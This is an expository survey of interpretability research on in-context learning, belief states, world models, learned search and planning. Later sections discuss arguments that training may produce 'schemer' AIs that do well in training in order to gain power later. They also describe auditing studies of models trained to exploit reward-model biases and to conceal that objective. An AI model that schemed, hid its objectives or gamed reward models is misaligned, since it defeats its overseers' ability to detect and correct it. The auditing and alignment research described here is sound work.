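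All these results depend on which texts the researchers used, as Bolukbasi's did. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around the model's safety training. The post also proposes a useful minimum standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

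A blind comparison would address the worry that people can find a unifying theme for anything. Researchers could collect sets of top examples, some from single neurons and others mixed from two unrelated neurons. Interpreters who didn't know which were which would write one description for each set, and other people would use the descriptions to predict responses to new inputs. If the descriptions of the mixed sets sounded just as convincing, a convincing description of the cat-and-car neuron would be very weak evidence of a unifying theme. If only the descriptions of single neurons predicted anything, that would support Cammarata. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test his 90% figure.

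## Do trained networks use the algorithm that a theory derives for them?

Cammarata described the cat-and-car neuron after seeing which images activate it. Other researchers first use mathematics to derive an algorithm that would solve a task, or the pattern that a good predictor's hidden states should form, and then look for it in a trained network. Working in this order leaves less room to fit a description to the results, but a derivation alone doesn't show what a network does.

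The main example is in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. Given several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", the model can label a new one, although its weights stay fixed. One theory is that the model runs gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains networks, inside its activations.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

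In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) studied linear regression. Each prompt gives N examples, each with an input x and a target y, followed by a query input. The targets follow a rule y = w·x, and w changes from prompt to prompt. The error to reduce is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the query q is then

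w·q = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·q)

An attention head can compute the right-hand side if its keys are the inputs xᵢ, its values are the targets yᵢ, and it multiplies the total by η/N. Ordinary attention turns the matches between query and keys into positive weights that add up to 1. The construction omits this step, so it uses linear attention.

Suppose the two examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query is 3. The rule is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. With η = 0.2:

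- Gradient descent gives w = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction is 1 × 3 = 3.
- Attention gives 0.1 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 0.1 × 30 = 3.

The two always agree because they multiply the same numbers in a different order. One step gets only halfway to 6, but the layer also subtracts its new predictions from the examples' targets. This leaves errors of 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2, which a second layer can use to take another step.

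The algebra proves that suitable weights exist, but not that small models trained on regression find them, or that large language models trained on ordinary text work this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that researchers had treated evidence for the first two claims as support for the claim about large language models.

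Proof that a transformer can implement an algorithm is also weak evidence that trained transformers use it, because transformers can implement many algorithms. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proved that transformers can approximate more advanced methods than gradient descent, including for tasks beyond linear regression.

### What small models learn

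The second claim has strong support for a single linear attention layer. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on prompts with ten examples and compared it with one step of gradient descent at the best step size. The two had the same loss and made almost identical predictions. After a correction for scale, the trained weights visibly matched the constructed ones, and a layer using the average of the two sets of weights worked equally well.

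Both also failed in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training. If we triple the inputs in the two examples above, the new pairs (3, 6) and (6, 12) still follow y = 2x, but a step size of 0.2 now gives w = 9 instead of 2. This shared failure is more informative than the shared success, because least squares, which calculates the best-fitting w exactly, would still give w = 2.

A single layer, however, has few alternatives because it can only add up products of the examples and the query, so it cannot solve the regression exactly. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no other setting of such a layer does better than one step of gradient descent. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes that the proof assumes normally distributed inputs. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Kwangjun Ahn and colleagues found that the optimum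 is a "preconditioned" step, which can move further in some directions than others.

Deeper models, with two or five layers, did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could still match them with GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step. But for the five-layer model they had to tune ten additional numbers, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss.

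Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, tested a rival, iterative Newton's method. With one-dimensional inputs, the exact solution is w = Σxᵢyᵢ / S, where S = Σxᵢ². Newton's method avoids the division by improving an estimate M of 1/S:

M(new) = 2M − M²S  and  w = M Σxᵢyᵢ

In the example, S = 5 and Σxᵢyᵢ = 10. If both methods start from w = 1 (so M = 0.1), their predictions for the query are:

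| Further steps | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 3 | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 4 | 5.813 | 5.9999 |

Each step of gradient descent halves the remaining error, while each step of Newton's method squares it, if error is measured as a fraction of the right answer. The two theories therefore predict that error will shrink at different rates from layer to layer.

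Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts with up to 40 examples and fitted a new output layer to the hidden states at each depth. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer improved the prediction by about as much as three steps of Newton's method. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps of gradient descent. When the inputs varied ten times as much in some directions as in others, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still matched 21 steps of Newton's method.

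This is good evidence against plain gradient descent in these models, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. BFGS, another method that uses information about curvature, fitted in much the same way, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer can run Newton's method at one step per layer, but the trained model advanced about three steps per layer, so it can't be using that exact construction. The new output layers are probes, which measure how good a prediction one can extract at each depth but not how the network produces it. Later work that Fu and colleagues cite found that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method, so the distinction between the rival algorithms is also unclear.

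The match may also be limited to familiar prompts. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers trained on in-context regression failed when the distribution of prompts changed. It concludes that the models may have memorised features of their training distribution instead of learning least squares. The failure is evidence against the models using least squares, but gradient descent with a fixed step size would fail too, as the tripled inputs show.

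### What large language models do

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) made the third claim, that GPT models implicitly perform gradient descent. The evidence was that examples in the prompt seemed to change a model's activations in much the same way as fine-tuning (further training) on those examples.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined this evidence with a language model of 1.3 billion parameters. One of the original measures was the cosine similarity between the two changes in the attention layers' output, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. But it rescaled all outputs to length 1 before calculating the changes. Subtracting the same rescaled starting vector from both results makes even unrelated changes look similar, and Deutch and colleagues showed that two random changes can score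 0.25.

They corrected the measures and added an untrained transformer, which can't learn in context, as a null model. The table gives the average scores over the five tasks they reported.

| Model | Change in attention output | Change in attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Untrained except for embeddings and normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Training makes no difference on the first measure and gives the model a modest advantage on the second, though only on some tasks. Deutch and colleagues also identified a reason to expect a poor match. In fine-tuning, the update to a layer depends on the layers after it, whereas in-context learning can only use information from earlier layers. When they fine-tuned each layer separately to remove this difference, similarity rose on both corrected measures but remained low.

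Shen and colleagues compared how LLaMA-7B behaved with examples in its prompt and after fine-tuning on the same examples. The prompted and fine-tuned models favoured different tokens. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model's accuracy was 36–49% on four classification tasks. It took 512 examples to reach 65–75%, roughly what the model achieved with a few examples in its prompt. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompt helps the model recognise a task it has already partly learned.

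Shen and colleagues also argue that the order of examples in a prompt affects a language model's answers, whereas standard gradient descent averages over all examples, so their order has no effect. This rules out an exact match with standard gradient descent, but not with online gradient descent, which takes the examples one at a time. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, the construction becomes online gradient descent when each token can attend only to earlier ones. Shen and colleagues did find the model more sensitive to order than two online variants, but they applied these variants to the model's own weights.

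Their argument from sparsity is weaker. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer zeros. But rotating the hidden state's axes would fill in the zeros without changing the computation.

Together, the two papers make it unlikely that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the language model itself. They provide less evidence about whether the model contains a small regression model and updates it, as in von Oswald's construction. Shen and colleagues tried fine-tuning the value matrix of a single layer, but they could not search everywhere such a model might be. The question was still open in 2026. *Learning without training* (2025) calls implicit gradient descent a prominent hypothesis, while *The Illusion of Replacement* considers the theory unsettled even for simple functions.

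### A fractal predicted in advance

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, began with a theory of what any optimal predictor has to keep track of. Their data came from hidden Markov models, processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities, b, is the belief state. After a token x, Bayes' rule gives

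b(new) = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x))

where T(x) contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x.

Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, one for each state. Suppose it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's token with probability 0.6 and each other token with probability 0.2. The observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each state. After A, the belief is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If B follows, the observer first accounts for the possible move, which changes the belief to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). The observer then multiplies each entry by the probability that its state emits B and rescales to get (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

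Each sequence of tokens leads to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. The points for all sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues could calculate this fractal from the process alone, before looking at any network.

They then trained a small transformer to predict the next token and used linear regression to map its 64-dimensional final hidden states to the calculated beliefs. The result closely resembled the predicted fractal. It appeared gradually during training, and a regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs between inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals by itself.

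The fractal is still weaker evidence that the network stores beliefs than it looks. In the example, the probability that the next token is A is 0.26 + 0.22 × (belief in state A), and the same holds for B and C. A network that stored only these next-token probabilities would produce the same fractal on a different scale.

A second process can separate the two possibilities, because many of its belief states imply the same probabilities for the next token. It emits two random bits and then their XOR, and an optimal predictor needs 36 belief states for it. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). However, Shai and colleagues found this pattern only when they combined all layers, and not in any single layer. The theory doesn't specify where the beliefs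 should be, which makes this prediction easier to satisfy. The linear encoding was still a real discovery, since a hand-built transformer can solve this task without it.

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied the update mechanism in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. Bayes' rule processes tokens one after another, but attention processes them in parallel, so they derived an approximation in which each earlier token makes a separate correction to the starting belief. For Mess3 with the probabilities above, a token's influence is multiplied by 0.55 with each further step back. For the sequence A, B, the approximation gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), while Bayes' rule gives (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

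Over all sequences, these differences produce another fractal. The researchers found this fractal in a trained transformer, after the attention layer, and the MLP then turned it into the fractal of true beliefs. The attention weights fell off at the predicted rate, and the vectors that attention copied pointed to the corners of a triangle, as derived. The intermediate fractal surprised the researchers, who explained it only afterward, so it was not an advance prediction. But one derivation accounts for several separate measurements, which would be hard to achieve by adjusting a description to fit them.

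### Beliefs in large language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, brought this theory back to in-context learning. They gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so the language models had probably never seen them. For every language model and process, linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs did very poorly.

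As the theory predicts, the probes found information beyond the next-token probabilities where beliefs contain it, and found none for Mess3. Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the part of the hidden state that the probes had identified. Predictions stayed about as good as normal when they patched and steered with suitable beliefs, but became much worse when they inserted an unrelated belief. This is evidence, missing from the 2024 study, that the network uses these beliefs.

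Two results are reasons for caution. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted only as accurately as a predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens. Balcells and colleagues found that its hidden states contained better predictions than its output, so the model was not making full use of them. Probes could also recover the beliefs for related processes better than the theory implies, so the hidden states contain some information that isn't specific to the process in the prompt.

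The theory is harder to test on ordinary text because nobody knows what process generates it. Shai and colleagues point out that a hidden Markov model can generate any data if it is allowed infinitely many states. The theory therefore predicts a particular shape only when a process is specified. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts and found 13 candidates. It calls the evidence preliminary, because several features can cover such a shape even if positions inside it don't help predict anything. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) avoids the problem of the unknown process by adding a known hidden variable to the text, but its evidence about the resulting geometry is only correlational.

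The shape may also be curved. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gave Llama 3.2 a series of random numbers and found that its estimates of their distribution lay along curved surfaces, which linear methods may not describe well.

### What a prior theory has to risk

Theories of the mind can also suggest what to look for. According to global workspace theory, most processing in the brain is automatic, and a small part becomes available for report, reasoning and flexible use. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a similar division in the company's model Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured the average effect of activations on the model's later output to find the concepts it was ready to put into words (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). These representations had all five properties that the researchers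 took from the theory. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) welcomed the finding because it makes the theory testable in a mechanism.

One of the properties, that the contents can be reported, partly follows from how the researchers selected the representations, so an intervention is more informative. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude still conversed fluently but lost its more advanced abilities when the researchers blocked these representations. A network without a workspace might show the same pattern if any damage affects hard tasks before easy ones. The result therefore supports the theory only if blocking other, equally influential activations has a different effect.

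A prior theory is most useful when it makes a prediction that could easily have failed, a rival theory predicts something else, and an intervention can tell the two apart. The proofs that transformers can run gradient descent or Newton's method don't test whether trained networks use either one, because the proofs would be valid even if no trained network did. Measuring the rate of improvement across layers did test both theories, and the result did not match plain gradient descent.

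An intervention could help distinguish gradient descent from Newton's method. In the example with two inputs, von Oswald's construction stores errors of 1 and 2 after its first layer. If a researcher sets the second error to 0, the next step of gradient descent should raise the prediction from 3 to 3.3 instead of 4.5. Fu's construction for Newton's method does not store these errors, so it gives no reason to expect 3.3.

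## Can world models, search or goals be inferred without looking inside?

Gradient descent and belief states are structures predicted for particular tasks. Some researchers argue more generally that a system which does well enough on varied tasks must contain a model of its world, search through possible plans or pursue a goal. If these arguments work, researchers can learn something about a network's internals from its performance, before running any probes or interventions.

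### World models

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Their agent receives a goal of one or more steps and chooses actions to achieve it. They assume that for goals of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

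The proof extracts the probabilities by giving the agent choices. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. The agent can meet its goal in two ways: turn left and then have the door open on at most 6 of 10 pulls, or turn right and have it open on more than 6. A competent agent turns towards the likelier outcome. Repeating this with other numbers in place of 6 reveals roughly how often the lever works. If the true probability is P, the error of the estimate is at most

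√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) with goals of up to 51 steps, the error bound is 0.1 when P is 0.5 and about 0.02 when P is 0.01. The second bound is twice the probability itself, so even a very capable agent may have a poor model of rare events. Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from an agent that only has to bring about the right next state, even a perfect one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that goals combining two sub-goals are enough.

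The theorem shows that the agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that its choices determine one, so an outsider can work the model out from them. A table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, although no part of the table would represent a probability. Similarly, the adding network's hidden state determined a + b, although the network never computed that sum. Researchers still have to intervene on a network to show that part of it represents its world and that the network uses this part to choose actions.

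### Search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines optimisers by their internal structure. A system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most trained networks resemble bottle caps in this respect, but training might produce a mesa-optimiser, the paper's term for a network that runs a search of its own.

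They give two reasons to expect this on some tasks. One is variety. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Suppose training supplies P bits in total and the network will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of searching by itself uses up f(x) bits of training. The rest has to be shared among the N situations, so each one gets

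(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x. With 5 situations, a network that never searches gets 1,000/5 = 200 bits in each, and one that does 50 bits of search gets (1,000 − 500)/5 + 50 = 150. With 100 situations, the network without search gets 10 bits in each, and the one with search gets 5 + 50 = 55.

The other reason is compression. A general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than a list of every turn in a long path through a maze. If training favours compact solutions, it might produce the general method even when it uses only one maze.

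Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model and list considerations against learned search. Search takes time, so a limit on computation favours ready-made rules. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, and a partly built search procedure may be no use. The argument depends most on the assumption that each situation needs a completely different policy. If one rule of thumb works in thousands of chess positions, training doesn't have to learn it separately for each one. The argument therefore gives a reason to look for learned search, especially in varied environments, but it can't replace looking inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like one, a prediction that researchers could later check.

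### Goals

A network that searches needs an objective, which may differ from the one its developers rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to head for doors or for red things, and it would behave the same in training either way.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines an argument that training will probably produce a "schemer", an AI that performs well in training as a way of gaining power later. The argument is based on the claim that, among the possible AIs that would perform well in training, more are schemers than non-schemers. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, whether the AI wants paperclips or happiness, because doing well in training would help it survive to pursue that goal. An AI that does well for other reasons needs a much more specific goal, such as getting the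 very thing its developers reward.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because training may not treat all the possibilities alike. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a person who prefers Mexican food may still choose the Mexican one. Even if there were 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming one, 100 steps of training that each halved the candidates would be enough to cancel the difference. He finds a vaguer version more persuasive, in which the many routes to scheming make it a possibility to take seriously unless there is a good reason to think training avoids it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a fairly advanced AI that has coherent goals and understands its situation, so the estimate isn't evidence that an AI would have such goals. Carlsmith writes that confusion about goal-directedness is one of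 the most likely ways in which the whole discussion of AI alignment could be misguided.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. More than 10^430,000,000 functions give the right answers on those examples, and almost all of them give wrong answers to nearly all other sums. Someone counting functions would therefore have expected the network to fail on new sums, but it succeeded.

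Belrose and Pope reject a version of the argument that counts only goals, which are supposed to underlie and explain behaviour. They say it presupposes a network with a separate "goal slot", whose contents could change while the rest of the network stayed the same and served the new goal. They expect training to produce a collection of rules for different contexts, which people may find convenient to describe as a goal. Even an explicit internal objective might not describe what a system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the planner considered vastly more plans, it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it would not start blackmailing the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits.

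Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's weights rather than functions. Training selects a setting, and many settings can implement the same function. Suppose a network's weights amount to 30 binary digits, and that a rule for addition takes up 10 of them and a table of memorised answers takes up 25. The leftover digits can have any value, so about a million settings (2²⁰) implement the rule and only 32 (2⁵) implement the table. If we count settings, we should therefore expect the network to generalise.

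This is a good reply to the comparison with overfitting, but the conclusion about scheming then depends on something nobody has measured. A schemer's goal may take up little space, but the schemer also needs the reasoning that leads from that goal to good behaviour in training. Hubinger conceded that researchers don't understand the space of network weights well enough to do the count, and Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning takes up more space than the simpler goal saves. Carlsmith also objected to treating goals as only descriptions of behaviour. A person who buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there has a representation of that aim, and it explains the purchase. Some networks may have such representations too, but we can't tell which ones from either side's argument.

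### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known search for a world model inside a network used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show each disc's current colour.

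Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of moves from 20 million random Othello games, without showing it a board or the rules. On new games, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model wasn't simply remembering games.

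Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% error on a randomly initialised network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer of the trained network, but on the random network they did little better than linear probes. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in a non-linear form.

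To test whether the model uses this information, they changed its hidden states until the probe's output showed a different colour for one square, and repeated the change at each later layer. They then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of mistakes per position from about 2.7 to about 0.1. It worked even for boards that could never occur in a real game, so the model can't have been looking up memorised positions.

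The encoding later turned out to be linear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues labelled the discs "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The table shows why this labelling matters. Let m be 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's.

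| m | t | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Black |
| 1 | −1 | White |
| −1 | 1 | White |
| −1 | −1 | Black |

The disc is black when m × t is 1, and no weighted sum of m and t can pick out those two rows. A probe with a hidden layer could do the multiplication. The new labels required no multiplication, so linear probes were enough. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies that rise from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% in the later ones. Researchers could also edit the model's internal board just by adding a "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the hidden states. The first team was right that the model tracks the board, but the non-linearity came from their choice of labels.

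A representation of the board is less than a world model in Richens's sense, which also has to predict how actions change the state. Although the rules of Othello are short, researchers who examined the model's internals in 2024 found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One such rule might be that if a player has just played A4, B4 holds an opponent's disc and C4 holds one of the player's own, then B4 changes colour. The researchers' best guess was that the model is a collection of such rules, though they couldn't exclude a more compact algorithm alongside them.

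*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fitted small decision trees to the neurons of one layer, and the trees described 913 of 2,048 neurons well. Disabling the neurons for a particular pattern of discs harmed the prediction of legal moves along that pattern about five to ten times as much as it harmed predictions for other patterns. This supports the claim that the neurons the trees describe well follow local rules, but more than half of the layer's neurons remain unexplained.

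### Orbits without gravity

Isaac Newton's laws can predict a planet's path, but so can Johannes Kepler's older discovery that planets move in ellipses. A few points are enough to fix the ellipse, and someone can then trace the rest of it without knowing about forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked which of the two a transformer learns when trained on orbits.

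The researchers tested how a transformer that predicted orbits very accurately would generalise from very little data. They trained it further on a few examples of a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and then tested it on other cases. A model that already organised orbits around Newton's laws should need only a few examples to get the rest right. The transformer predicted the wrong forces, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a nonsensical law of gravity.

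Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on Othello. When asked to reconstruct whole boards, a model could get several squares wrong and still produce a board with exactly the right legal moves. This fits better with the model having learned local rules than with it having a complete internal board. The probe results can still hold, because a hidden state can contain information about the board even if further training builds more readily on something else. Models that did better on tests of this kind also learned related new tasks better.

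*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigated why gravity had not appeared. Transformers learned to fit ellipses when they could attend to a long stretch of past positions, but came to represent forces when attention was restricted to the most recent ones. The last few positions give a planet's location and velocity, and predicting the next position from these requires the planet's acceleration, which depends on the force. Equally accurate predictions can therefore come from different world models, and a detail of the architecture can determine which one a network learns. The theorem about agents doesn't apply, because these models only predict and don't have to reach a goal.

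### Look-ahead in chess

The prediction about chess could be tested on Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search, but the network can also choose a move by itself in a single forward pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), studied the network without the search. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can patch activations one square at a time.

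The researchers used chess puzzles in which the best move depends on later moves. They changed each position slightly so that the best move was different, then copied the activations for one square at a time from the network's run on the changed position into its run on the original. The squares involved in the immediate move had an unusually large effect on the network's output, and so did the square where the same player's following move would land. Some attention heads carried information from that later square back to the square of the first move. In positions where the network rated one line of play as clearly best, a simple probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

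This is evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them, as Hubinger and colleagues expected. But Jenner and colleagues chose unusually complicated positions, so we can't infer from their results how often look-ahead matters in ordinary ones. They also followed only one line of play, so they did not test whether the network compares alternatives, as a full search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found some evidence that the network considers alternative lines and uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions.

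A network may look ahead without acting on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences for certain moves can override look-ahead in a chess network. In those cases, predictions based only on the look-ahead algorithm would be wrong.

### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned to play by trial and error. Its designers gave it neither a planner nor a model of the game.

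Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read off, for each square of the level, the direction from which the agent would later step onto it and the direction in which it would push a box off it. Together, these readings map a route the agent has yet to take. As the agent processed a level, parts of the plan grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the agent dropped routes that turned out not to work. Bush and colleagues also added the probes' vectors to the agent's activations to change the mapped route, and the agent then followed routes it would not otherwise have chosen.

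The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. This ability appeared at the same stage of training as the plans, as we would expect if the agent used the time to improve them. This is closer to search than the chess result, because researchers could see the agent revise a plan before acting. But the interventions changed the agent's route, and do not show whether it internally represents the goal its routes serve.

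### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model produces one token at a time, so it could write a rhyming line by improvising until it reaches the last word. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used circuit tracing to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word and inserted another, the model wrote a line that ended in the new word. This worked only if they intervened at the line break, several tokens before the final word. Across all the tasks they tried, including this one, they found the method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of prompts.

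Later work on open models has had mixed results. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the intervention with seven combinations of model and transcoder. In all seven, and for all 247 pairs of prompt and inserted word with a detectable effect, it worked only at the last token of the prompt, where the model was about to produce its next word. We would expect this result if the models were improvising. The transcoders may have missed a plan encoded in some other way, but that would need separate evidence.

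*What's the plan?* (2026) reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. It took the average difference in activations between lines with different rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and added it near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme in models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. However, the end of the first line is also where a model stores the sound it has to match. A model that improvised would still have to store this sound, so changing it would change the rhyme whether or not the model had already picked a word.

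Activation patching suggests that many models only remember the first line's rhyme word. In one comparison, probes could decode the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in several open models, but patching those activations had almost no effect except in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept using the rhyme word at the end of the first line. In Gemma, five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the transfer of rhyme information to the line break.

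A real plan should also influence the words leading up to the rhyme. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen call this backward planning and distinguish it from forward planning, in which an early representation merely affects the final word. They steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, and the larger ones, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, changed their last word. When they gave the same models the words leading up to that rhyme without steering, the models returned to the original rhyme about 60% of the time, so the steered text had done little to prepare for the new one. These models seem to represent an intended rhyme early without choosing the preceding words to fit it.

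### Looking for a planted goal

Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* (2025) tested whether researchers can discover a model's goal. One group trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing the objective.

The objective was to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model first read invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide its objective when asked. It later exploited biases that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting, which is the best evidence that it had learned something more general than a list of habits. Building the model took several months, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers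 forced Claude to become deceptive*.

Three of the teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective or worrying behaviour that followed from it. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. The exercise shows that access to more than behaviour helped. It doesn't show how much of the success came from looking inside the network, because the training data included documents that described the biases.

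Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore describes AI agents that can repeat audits. On the same model, a single agent identified the hidden objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that others could test their own methods on it.

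*AuditBench* (2026) widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secretly favouring one country. It rewrote training answers that might have revealed the behaviour, so that the models would learn not to admit to it. Interpretability tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help an auditing agent with access to them. The success of the audits also depended heavily on how the behaviour had been trained in, as results from the model organisms with quirks about submarines and Italian food had suggested.

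Finding a planted goal is easier than finding out whether an ordinary model has a goal. The teams knew there was something to find, that it could be stated in a sentence, and that someone could confirm the answer. An ordinary model may have no single objective, or one that matches no human concept. If auditors find nothing in an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether they missed something.

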